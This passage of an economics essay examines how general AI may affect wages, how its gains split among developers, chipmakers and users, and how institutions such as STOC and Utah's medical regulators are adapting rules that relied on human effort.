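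The effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks the software takes over. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans's own account of this research, describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the two can move in opposite directions. If software does a bookkeeper's data entry, the remaining job takes more expertise, so pay may rise while fewer people qualify. If software does a taxi driver's route-finding, almost anyone with a licence can do the job, so pay may fall while the number of drivers grows.

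These benefits to workers end once software can do the last task. If a program did the consultant's fourth task at a quality of 8, the firm would no longer need her. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, also finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the rest, but automating all of them lowers it. A narrow tool will usually automate only some steps, while a general system is more likely to automate them all.

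### If computers could do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages in the long run if AI can do every kind of work. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy can keep growing without limit only if the amount of bottleneck work, or its price, also rises without limit. Bottleneck work may include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, such as literature, hospitality and perhaps the work of judges.

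His results rest on two premises:

- Computers can do every task people do now, at some finite cost in computing power, or compute.
- The supply of compute grows without limit.

Suppose compute did half of the bottleneck work and people did the other half. As compute grew, its half would expand while the human half stayed the same size. Eventually a little extra compute would be worth far more in the human half, so firms would move some there. In the end, compute does some of every kind of bottleneck work, whether or not people also do it.

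This changes the arithmetic of wages. Take an economy with 100 units of compute and a workforce whose work would take another 100 units to replace. While each does tasks the other can't, output might be the square root of their product:

√(100 × 100) = 100

Workers earn half of this. If compute grows 99-fold, output and wages both rise about tenfold, because each worker has far more compute to work with. Once compute can do everything, however, output depends on the sum:

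output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace the workers)

A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers start with half the income here too, but when compute grows to 9,900 units, their share falls to 1 percent and their wage doesn't change. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes compute that could otherwise produce $40 of output, she earns $40 for that hour, because a firm would rent the compute rather than pay her more. Supplementary jobs that firms leave to people pay less than the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

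A labour share near zero does not have to mean poverty. Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AI, because a group of workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He accepts that this argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy also uses. He replies that the combined total of wages and income from such resources would still rise, but workers who own none of these resources may not benefit.

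In an extended version of the model, compute is also used for science, and wages keep growing. Restrepo's formulas imply that if compute grew by 30 percent a year and ideas became harder to find at a plausible rate (a value of 3 for his parameter β), technology and wages would both grow by 10 percent a year, while output would grow by 40 percent. Workers' share of income would fall toward zero because output would grow faster than wages, even though workers would be getting richer faster than almost any workforce in history.

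Individual workers could still struggle during the transition. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but automating a task requires a new algorithm, whole occupations can lose that task as soon as the algorithm is found. When AI takes over workers' last remaining task, their pay drops immediately because it had included a premium for a skill nobody else could supply.

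### Testing the two premises

The usual objection to Restrepo's first premise is that people value some services because a person provides them. He replies that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, has detailed information about its patient and is always available, and doubts that many patients would insist on a human instead. His reply is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a correct diagnosis, but less persuasive where they want a human to be the one doing it, because more compute cannot make a system human. For example, people still watch chess grandmasters, although Stockfish plays far better than any of them.

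The labour share would still approach zero if some jobs stayed human, provided that people spent a shrinking part of their income on that work. But if people always spent 5 percent of their income on live human performance, and the number of performers stayed fixed, the performers' pay would rise as fast as the economy. Live performance would then be bottleneck work that computers couldn't do, so the first premise would be false and the labour share would never fall below 5 percent. Coyle expects economic value to shift towards human relationships and trust, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Whether the labour share approaches zero therefore depends partly on what rich people will want, which nobody can infer from today's spending.

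The second premise can't be literally true on a finite planet, but the main result requires only a large amount of compute. If compute stopped growing at 99 times the amount needed to replace all workers, workers would still receive only about 1 percent of income.

How soon this might happen depends partly on computing capacity. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all those computers, so even a perfect AI that needed as much compute as a brain could at first replace very few people. By his figures, computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s, and at that pace it would take roughly 25 to 40 years to match the combined capacity of human brains. It could happen much sooner, because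 an AI system might need far less compute than a brain for the same work and companies are building data centres very quickly.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues apply the task model to the next few years. They differ in how many tasks AI can help with and how often people use it for them. Together, these two factors put the share of all work done with AI at 4, 12 or 30 percent. The table shows the results at the start of 2030.

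| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

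The scenarios differ most in breadth, but their assumptions about automation and new tasks also matter. In the modest scenario, AI does half of its tasks without a worker, and one new human task appears for every two it automates. In the extreme scenario, it does 90 percent of its tasks without a worker, and no new ones appear. After subtracting new tasks, workers lose 1 percent of their tasks in the modest scenario and 27 percent in the extreme one. Breadth accounts for a factor of 7.5 in that 27-fold difference, and the other assumptions account for a factor of 3.6. If AI did 30 percent of all work, as in the extreme scenario, but the modest scenario's assumptions about automation and new tasks held, workers would lose only 7.5 percent of their tasks, close to the 6.75 percent in the substantial scenario.

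Even in the extreme scenario, workers can move to occupations that AI does not affect. The model assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62 percent of workers, and that robotics does not advance rapidly. Electricians and carers become scarce compared with everything else the economy produces, so their pay rises by a third. This scenario matches the middle of the earlier table, where machines do a lot but some tasks are still done only by people. Capable robots would move the economy towards the bottom of the table.

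In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because labour's share of GDP is a quarter smaller but GDP is a third larger. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, considers this the central point, since it shows that labour income need not fall when labour's share does. But the combined pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, and other occupations gain nearly as much money as the cognitive ones lose. Owners of capital receive the whole increase in GDP. To keep cognitive workers' income at its old level, the government would have to redistribute about 9 percent of GDP, which is close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare.

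The wage results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital, such as data centres. The standard version assumes that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent, and the average wage in the extreme scenario is then 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If supply increased by only 1 percent, the average wage would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If unlimited capital were available at the old price, the average wage would be 30 percent higher. Unemployment depends on how fast wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, the unemployment rate for cognitive workers in the extreme scenario is 2.6 percent instead of 17.9 percent, but their pay falls by 42 percent.

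Korinek and colleagues also combine the substantial scenario's breadth with scarce capital and the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and finding work. In this case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. In the ordinary substantial scenario, which has the same breadth, labour income rises by 1.4 percent. Premise 4 is therefore incomplete as a claim about wages, because breadth alone doesn't determine whether workers as a group gain or lose.

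Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and Gans and Goldfarb's result gives that doubt some support. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. The model also doesn't follow individual workers, so it provides little information about people who lose one career and start again at the bottom of another.

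### How far AI has spread through work

Records of chatbot use show that AI applies to many occupations, but only to part of the work in each. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, such as explaining regulations or maintaining records, and scored each occupation by how many of its activities people used AI for successfully. Most occupations had some overlap, because most involve handling information. Scores were barely correlated with pay (0.13). Use also became more varied over the nine months, as the number of activities that made up three quarters of users' goals rose from 20 to 28.

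The conversations came from a free consumer chatbot, and many users were probably not at work. An activity also needed to make up only 0.05 percent of use to count towards an occupation's score. Anthropic's measure for Claude is stricter. It is the estimated share of each occupation's working time that goes to tasks with significant work-related use of Claude, with use that only assists a worker counted at half weight. According to Korinek and colleagues, this share averaged 22 percent in cognitive occupations in late 2025 but 1 percent in all others. This supports their assumption that manual and care work is still a refuge, at least from chatbots.

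People also delegate tasks to AI, as well as asking it for advice. They did so in about half of conversations on Claude's website and three quarters of its use through other companies' software. But delegating a task doesn't replace a whole job. Leading models match or beat professionals on many of the single tasks in GDPval, but even the best agent on the Remote Labor Index falls short on most whole projects. Gans and Goldfarb's model suggests that workers could gain while this gap lasts, because clients still need someone to do the parts AI can't do. But scores on the index are rising quickly, so the gap may not last long.

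### Jobs and pay so far

Studies of employment records disagree about whether AI has begun to reduce the number of jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. In the August 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. There was no such fall among more experienced workers in the same occupations. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work rather than assist with it, and employment changed more than pay.

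For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024, workers who had adopted chatbots earned no more or less than would be expected without them. The original version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

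These results may be compatible. The Danish study mostly measures what happened to people who already had jobs, while the American one finds harm among people trying to start a career. A firm can respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors long before it cuts anyone's pay. But young American workers also faced higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring after 2022, and comparing employees within the same firm removes the effects of these only if they affected juniors and seniors equally. The American study also mainly counts jobs, so it can't show whether the people who missed out found work elsewhere, which is the most important question for the task model.

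By mid-2026, the Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo and colleagues judged the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed. They saw evidence of some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and thought most of the transition was probably still ahead. Workers' share of US income did fall to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as Axios reports, but it had been shrinking already. (The scenarios start from a conventional figure of 60 percent, so the two levels aren't comparable.)

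A calm labour market in 2026 is weak evidence about the labour market in 2030. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios all start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027, so small effects in 2026 fit the extreme scenario about as well as the modest one.

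## Who captures the gains from general AI

In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, owners of capital receive the whole increase in GDP. But these owners include AI developers, chipmakers and every company that uses AI, and people who own no capital can still benefit from a free chatbot. According to Premise 4, AI developers will gain a great deal of power over markets because so many activities depend on their models.

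A general model gives its developer a larger market, because it can do many kinds of work for many kinds of customers. But that variety also makes it harder to charge each customer what the model is worth to them, because a hospital, a bank and a student value it very differently and the developer knows little about their work.

### Why wide use can pay badly

Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues (2021), in *Profiting from enabling technologies?*, compare inventions that have one use with "enabling" technologies, which work in several industries but may not be important enough to count as general-purpose technologies. An inventor's return is roughly

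value in each industry × share of that value the inventor keeps × number of industries

Suppose a laser designed for skin clinics is worth $10 million to them, and its maker keeps half, or $5 million. A more general laser works in five industries but fits each one less well, so it is worth $8 million in each, or $40 million in total. If its maker keeps a tenth of that, the maker earns $4 million.

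The inventor of a general technology tends to capture a smaller share of the gains because the technology is harder to protect and takes more to bring to market. A patent protects best if it covers every use, but when physicists built the first laser around 1960, nobody knew what most of its uses would be. The owner also has to watch for copying in industries it doesn't understand. And an invention usually needs complementary assets, such as factories, distributors or data, before anyone can use it. A company with one product may be able to buy these assets, but a company whose technology serves dozens of industries can't own them all, as Teece (2018) points out in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*. Whoever controls a scarce asset can demand a large part of the gains. Teece concludes that pioneers of general-purpose technologies can typically extract "only a tiny fraction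 of the value".

For example, the Silicon Valley company Echelon launched a networking technology in 1990 for automated systems in buildings, factories, homes and transport. Tens of millions of devices came to use its standards, but Echelon lacked the assets to compete in so many industries, and another company bought it in 2018 for $45 million.

Gambardella and colleagues also examined 7,290 patented inventions. Among single-use inventions, stronger legal protection was associated with more licensing and sales, as standard theory predicts. Among enabling technologies, they found no clear relationship. This suggests that patents are less useful to owners of enabling technologies, but the data cover how owners commercialised their inventions, not how much they earned.

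### One model, a hundred customers

Suppose a developer offers an AI model to 100 companies. The model is worth $100 million a year to ten of them, $30 million to another 30, and $10 million to the remaining 60, for a total of $2.5 billion. Running it costs almost nothing. The developer can't tell how much the model is worth to each company, so it charges them all the same price. The most profitable price is $30 million. Forty companies buy at that price, and the developer earns $1.2 billion, or 48 percent of the potential value. A narrow product worth $25 million a year to each of 100 companies would have the same potential value, but its maker could capture all of it by charging $25 million.

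Now somebody releases a free model that gives each company 80 percent as much value. The developer can charge only for the difference, so its best price falls to $6 million and its earnings to $240 million.

Finally, suppose both models need special chips that only one company makes, and there are enough chips for only 40 customers. The chipmaker can charge $24 million per customer, because a company that values the better model at $30 million would gain $24 million even from the free one. Each of the 40 companies then pays $24 million for chips and $6 million for the better model.

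| Gains in $ million a year | Developer | Chipmaker | Users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, plentiful chips | 1,200 | 0 | 700 | 1,900 |
| Free rival, plentiful chips | 240 | 0 | 2,140 | 2,380 |
| Free rival, scarce chips | 240 | 960 | 700 | 1,900 |

The free rival triples what users gain when chips are plentiful. If chips are scarce, the chipmaker collects everything the developer lost, so users gain no more than they did when the developer had no rival. The chipmaker then earns four times as much as the developer because its product is the scarce one, even though a chip only does calculations and the model can do many kinds of work.

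Real developers can earn more than they would by charging every customer the same amount. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so heavy users pay more. But tokens are a rough guide to value, because a page of a merger agreement takes about as many tokens as a page of a school essay.

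### Revenue and profit in 2026

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading developers, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion in early October, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the companies count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. On Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

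Profits have not kept pace with revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The loss includes about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The largest cost was computing, at $9.9 billion, or 58 percent of revenue, according to the investment research firm Sacra. About $5 billion of that went on short-term capacity, for which Anthropic paid much more than under its long-term contracts. OpenAI's loss was larger relative to revenue in 2025, when it spent $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion, with close to half of the spending going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according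 to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

The chipmaker Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October. Its operating income was $77.5 billion, which was 67% of its revenue and more than four times Anthropic's revenue.

These figures fit the example with scarce chips, but they probably exaggerate the chipmaker's long-run share of the gains. Buyers pay for chips upfront and use them for years, and part of the money comes from investors who expect much larger AI revenues later. The scarcity may also ease or shift to other inputs. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips have also become more expensive,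 so memory makers may be taking some of the gains.

### What users gain

Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates this surplus from a March 2026 survey of about 1,900 American users of AI tools. Each person was asked whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each offer, the researchers estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to give up the tools for a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that makes $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026, with more users but slightly less value per user.

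Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, which would leave users with about 92 percent of the combined total. The revenue figure may be too low, because it comes from a forecast published in July 2025 and OpenAI alone took in $13 billion that year. Even if revenue were twice as high, users would keep about 86 percent.

The estimate of AI's value to users is less certain than the revenue figure. It may be too high, because the question was hypothetical and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. On the other hand, 12 percent of users refused even $500, and the estimate leaves out any value they place on AI above that amount. The typical user gains far less than the average suggests, since half would give up AI for about $11 a month.

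Users value AI so differently that developers find it hard to charge for all the value they provide. In Collis's figures for 2024, 42 percent of users would have turned down $20 to give up AI for a month, and 12 percent would have turned down $400. No single subscription price suits both groups. A developer can sell a more expensive plan to heavy users, but it can't easily identify people who use a free chatbot twice a month and value it highly.

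These surveys don't measure what companies gain from using AI. A law firm that cuts its costs keeps the savings only until rival firms do the same and lower their fees, which passes the benefit to clients. Developers' revenue has grown much faster in 2026 than the estimated consumer surplus, so their share of the total may be rising. But much of that revenue comes from businesses, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the surplus businesses receive.

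### Open-weight rivals

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) compared it with other open models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from China and Mistral Large 4 from France, and with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the percentage scores on four tests.

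| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (agent tasks) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Amazon's private programming tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Ergo and Kimi match the closed models on the first two tests but fall well behind on the others. Amazon considers its private tasks the most objective test because it kept them out of Ergo's training data. Amazon also had an incentive to present Ergo favourably, which makes it more believable that Ergo trails Opus 5.5 by 20 points on those tasks.

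The open models are cheap. Two days after Ergo's release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine companies offering to run it. Amazon charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and the cheapest company charged 10 percent less. Yang (2026) reports on the Chinese news site DoNews that, by Amazon's figures, an average programming task costs $1.41 with Ergo, about 10 percent less than with Kimi.

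With so many sellers of an identical product, none can charge much above its costs. Developers of closed models can still charge extra where their models are clearly better, such as on scientific work, but have less room to do so on routine programming. Anthropic's filing shows that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3 percent, compared with the previous quarter. Nolan says competition may be the cause.

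Few customers have switched to open models so far. Carollo and colleagues cite surveys and spending data from the first half of 2026 in which fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI, and fewer than 6 percent of the businesses covered, used open models or the platforms associated with them. Use of open models was growing quickly within services that send each request to a suitable low-cost model. Customers of these services tend to be sophisticated, heavy users. A cheap alternative can hold down prices even if few customers switch to it, as long as they could switch easily.

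Giving away a model that was expensive to build makes sense for a company that profits from a complement. Cheap models increase demand for the computers Amazon rents out. Nvidia may have a similar reason for agreeing to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open models, since running those models requires chips.

### Will a few companies dominate?

The case for concentration begins with fixed costs. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of interconnected chips. Carollo and colleagues describe the American industry as dominated by a handful of companies. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training. That is a tenth of revenue for a developer with sales of $100 billion, but five sixths for one with sales of $12 billion. Few newcomers could make commitments like Anthropic's, which EconoTimes puts at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and about half due after 2030.

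A general model's developer may also learn from use in many fields. If lawyers' corrections teach a model to read contracts more carefully, the improvement may also help insurers and accountants, whom a rival that serves only lawyers can't sell to. Higher sales then pay for more computing and data, which improve the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this loop for AI progress as a whole and doesn't show that one company would pull ahead. A developer also learns less from use if customers don't let it train on their data.

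Breadth also makes it easier for a developer to enter its customers' businesses. A developer that sells its model to companies making legal software can see how popular legal work is and launch its own product. It would then keep the profit those companies used to make. In the past, the need for specialised staff and distribution in each industry prevented this, as Echelon found. But if AI can do much of the selling, design and support for a product, a developer might supply the staff and distribution itself. An AI firm whose agents coordinate well could also grow much larger than one staffed by people.

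Those who expect competition to pass most of the gains to users also have a good argument from fixed costs. Once several companies have trained similar models, each can gain by selling below the full cost, as long as the price covers the cost of running the model. High fixed costs can therefore lead to price wars as well as monopoly. Customers seem willing to switch. Respondents in the March survey used 2.6 AI products on average, and people valued access about equally whichever brand they used. Past technologies followed this pattern too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured only about 3 percent of the total benefits of major advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Teece, in *Enabling Technology, Social Returns to Innovation, and Antitrust*, puts the benefits to society at no less than three times the innovator's own return,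 and probably more for enabling technologies. (Such spillovers are also why private companies may invest too little in broad technologies.)

At the end of 2026, the case that AI is a competitive market is stronger for ordinary tasks, because cheap open models are close to the best closed ones on some work and developers' profits are small. The case for concentration is stronger for the hardest tasks, where closed models have a large lead and a customer may have no alternative. The case for concentration would also grow stronger if Amazon and other companies stopped paying to develop open models. Both sides could be partly right, since an industry can have three giant companies that compete hard and earn little.

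### What would settle the question

Market share is poor evidence of who captures the gains. A better test would be to ask users how much they would need to be paid to give up one AI tool while keeping all the others. Existing surveys ask about giving up every tool at once, which measures what the tools are worth to users together, not what any one developer could charge. If people would give up their usual chatbot for $2 a month but would want $124 a month to give up all chatbots, competition would be strong. If the two amounts were close, the developer of their usual chatbot would have considerable power to raise prices.

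A fall in the cost of computing would be another test of how strong competition is. Strong competition would force developers to pass on to customers most of the savings they could otherwise keep as higher profit margins. Anthropic's planned move from short-term computing to cheaper long-term capacity may provide an early example. But it has been paying unusually high prices, so its margins could recover at first even in a competitive market.

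The argument about developers entering their customers' businesses needs evidence from particular industries, such as legal software. When a developer launches its own product, regulators could check whether it gives that product earlier access to new models, or lower prices, than it gives competitors that depend on the same models. They could also track what happens to those competitors. If most of them moved to another model and kept their customers, the breadth of the developer's models would have given it a larger market but little control over that market.

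## Institutions that depend on people

Courts and regulators can limit what a powerful company does to its customers, but AI also affects how well these institutions work. Many of their rules work only because certain things require a person's effort or consent, although this condition is seldom written into the rules.

A narrow AI capability tends to disrupt one rule and leave people with alternatives, while a general one can disrupt the rule and its alternatives together. Suppose a town has to answer every letter it receives about a proposed building. The staff can keep up if a letter takes an hour to write and 50 residents send one, but not if software can write one in seconds and 5,000 arrive. If the software can only write letters, the town could ask people to telephone or speak at a hearing instead. An AI system that can also make phone calls and draft legal appeals would strain such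 alternatives too.

### When a proof no longer shows understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chooses its talks each year from submitted papers. A strong paper used to be good evidence that its authors understood the subject, because hardly anyone could prove an important theorem without understanding it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools now make it much easier to solve important open problems without knowing the field or why they matter.

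The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 is an extreme example. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems. A computer had checked the proof, but Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release were yet understood by any human. Complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him the paper was impossible to read without help from AI.

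STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but the public list of submissions showed 1,665 in early November. Even if only one member of the 99-person committee read each paper, each member would have about 17 to read, compared with eight for 800 submissions. Some papers may have dropped out later, because authors still had to send a video by 16 November.

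The video is the conference's most direct response to the problem. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on camera and explain the paper for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk but not to give it. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC also limits each author to five papers, shows reviewers the authors' names, makes all submissions public, and lets authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose it.

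Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, expects the video to check authors' understanding and to discourage people from submitting papers they generated with a few prompts. But in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) he worries that it will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers, and that the five-paper limit will hurt some students with active advisers. Fortnow thinks AI could already generate a video of an author explaining a paper, but at a prohibitive cost. That cost may fall, and STOC would then need another test, such as live questions, which would take more of the reviewers' time.

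A limit per author also does little to offset growth in the number of authors. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, according to STOC's figures. ICLR allows up to 20 papers per author but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. This should reduce the number of weak papers, but it puts talented newcomers at some disadvantage.

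University hiring shows how a general capability can weaken several kinds of evidence at once. A department that no longer trusts a candidate's list of papers would normally rely more on recommendation letters, but *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that many of these now seem AI-generated too. Departments could ask candidates how they used AI, but candidates will word their answers carefully once hiring depends on them. A group of theory faculty recommends considering at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones, and testing much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. The test could be a blackboard talk, which takes more of the department's time than counting papers.

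### One prescription at a time

In medicine, the law often explicitly requires a person's approval. American patients generally need a licensed professional to approve a prescription drug, but in October 2026 Utah began a one-year exception for acne. As Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, an app from Nolla Health analyses a patient's medical history and photographs of their face, then scores the severity of the acne. It handles only mild to moderate cases and refers the others to a doctor.

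Nolla's app can prescribe only from a short list of skin treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors approve the first 100 prescriptions before patients receive them, review the next 400 afterwards, and then check only a sample. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), prohibits the company from using the exception for anything else and from disclaiming liability for harm to patients.

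Language models can discuss almost any illness, but there are reasons to approve them for one use at a time. If doctors find no serious mistakes in 500 cases, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about one in 170, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a blood thinner. A human doctor's licence covers nearly every condition because years of training and exams are reasonable evidence of broad competence. AI systems are often less consistent across tasks, so a good record with acne is weak evidence that a system will handle asthma well.

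An earlier Utah pilot uses AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the request because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board has only an advisory role. Doctors' organised objections had less force than the old rule that required a doctor to sign each prescription.

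The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that review in pilots like Utah's becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Utah replies that each stage must prove safe before the next begins, and that patients can always ask for a human. This reply addresses the first stage better than the last, in which doctors would check random samples. Being able to ask for a human is useful as long as enough doctors still handle similar cases. If AI took over most routine medicine, new doctors would get less practice and might become worse at catching its mistakes.

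Approving each use separately also takes a long time. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added three pilots in October, covering acne, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. A state that approved four uses a year would need 25 years to approve a hundred.

Utah is drafting a law that would cover clinical AI in general. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system can act before a provider reviews its decision, under an approved written protocol. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", in which a provider evaluates the specific output for the patient before the patient receives it. Checking a sample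 afterwards would not count as meaningful review. The company would be held responsible as a health care provider and could face malpractice claims.

### Regulating uses or capabilities

Utah's pilots regulate AI by its use. A government can also impose duties on a model's developer because of what the model can do, before anyone knows all the ways people will use it. The European Union's AI Act does both, but the EU has postponed most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

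The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that they have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must, for example, publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the largest models have further duties concerning systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, according to the National Law Review. At the end of 2026, the EU can therefore penalise developers of general models for breaking these rules, but most of its detailed rules for high-risk uses do not yet apply.

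Regulating by use makes sense because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. It also draws on regulators' existing expertise. In Utah, for example, the AI office has to work with the agency that regulates an industry to grant an exception, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. However, this approach works badly for faults that many products share. If a thousand products use one model, dozens of agencies might each have to discover the same fault, although the developer could have fixed it once.

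Rules based on capability can reach that developer directly, and they also cover uses that no agency has listed. But they require officials to judge a model before they have much evidence of what it does in practice, and to decide which models count as general, which can be disputed, as it has been for AlphaFold. A general model probably needs both kinds of rule, because good evidence about the model can't establish whether a particular hospital uses it safely. The EU has begun to connect the two. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems when one company makes both the system and the general model behind it. National authorities still oversee some exceptions.

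Utah's draft law instead sorts systems by how much they do before a person decides. This is easier to check than a model's full range of abilities, and it applies to new medical uses without a new pilot for each. It also directly protects the human consent that the old prescription rule required.

### Why rulers and firms need people

STOC and Utah changed their rules because AI had made people less necessary for one kind of work. Three works from 2025 consider what might happen if people became unnecessary for most kinds. They support an argument that depends on four claims:

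- Rulers and firms serve ordinary people partly because they need their labour, taxes and cooperation.
- People can refuse to provide these things.
- AI could replace people in most of the roles that give them this power.
- Ownership, voting and law would not fully make up for the loss.

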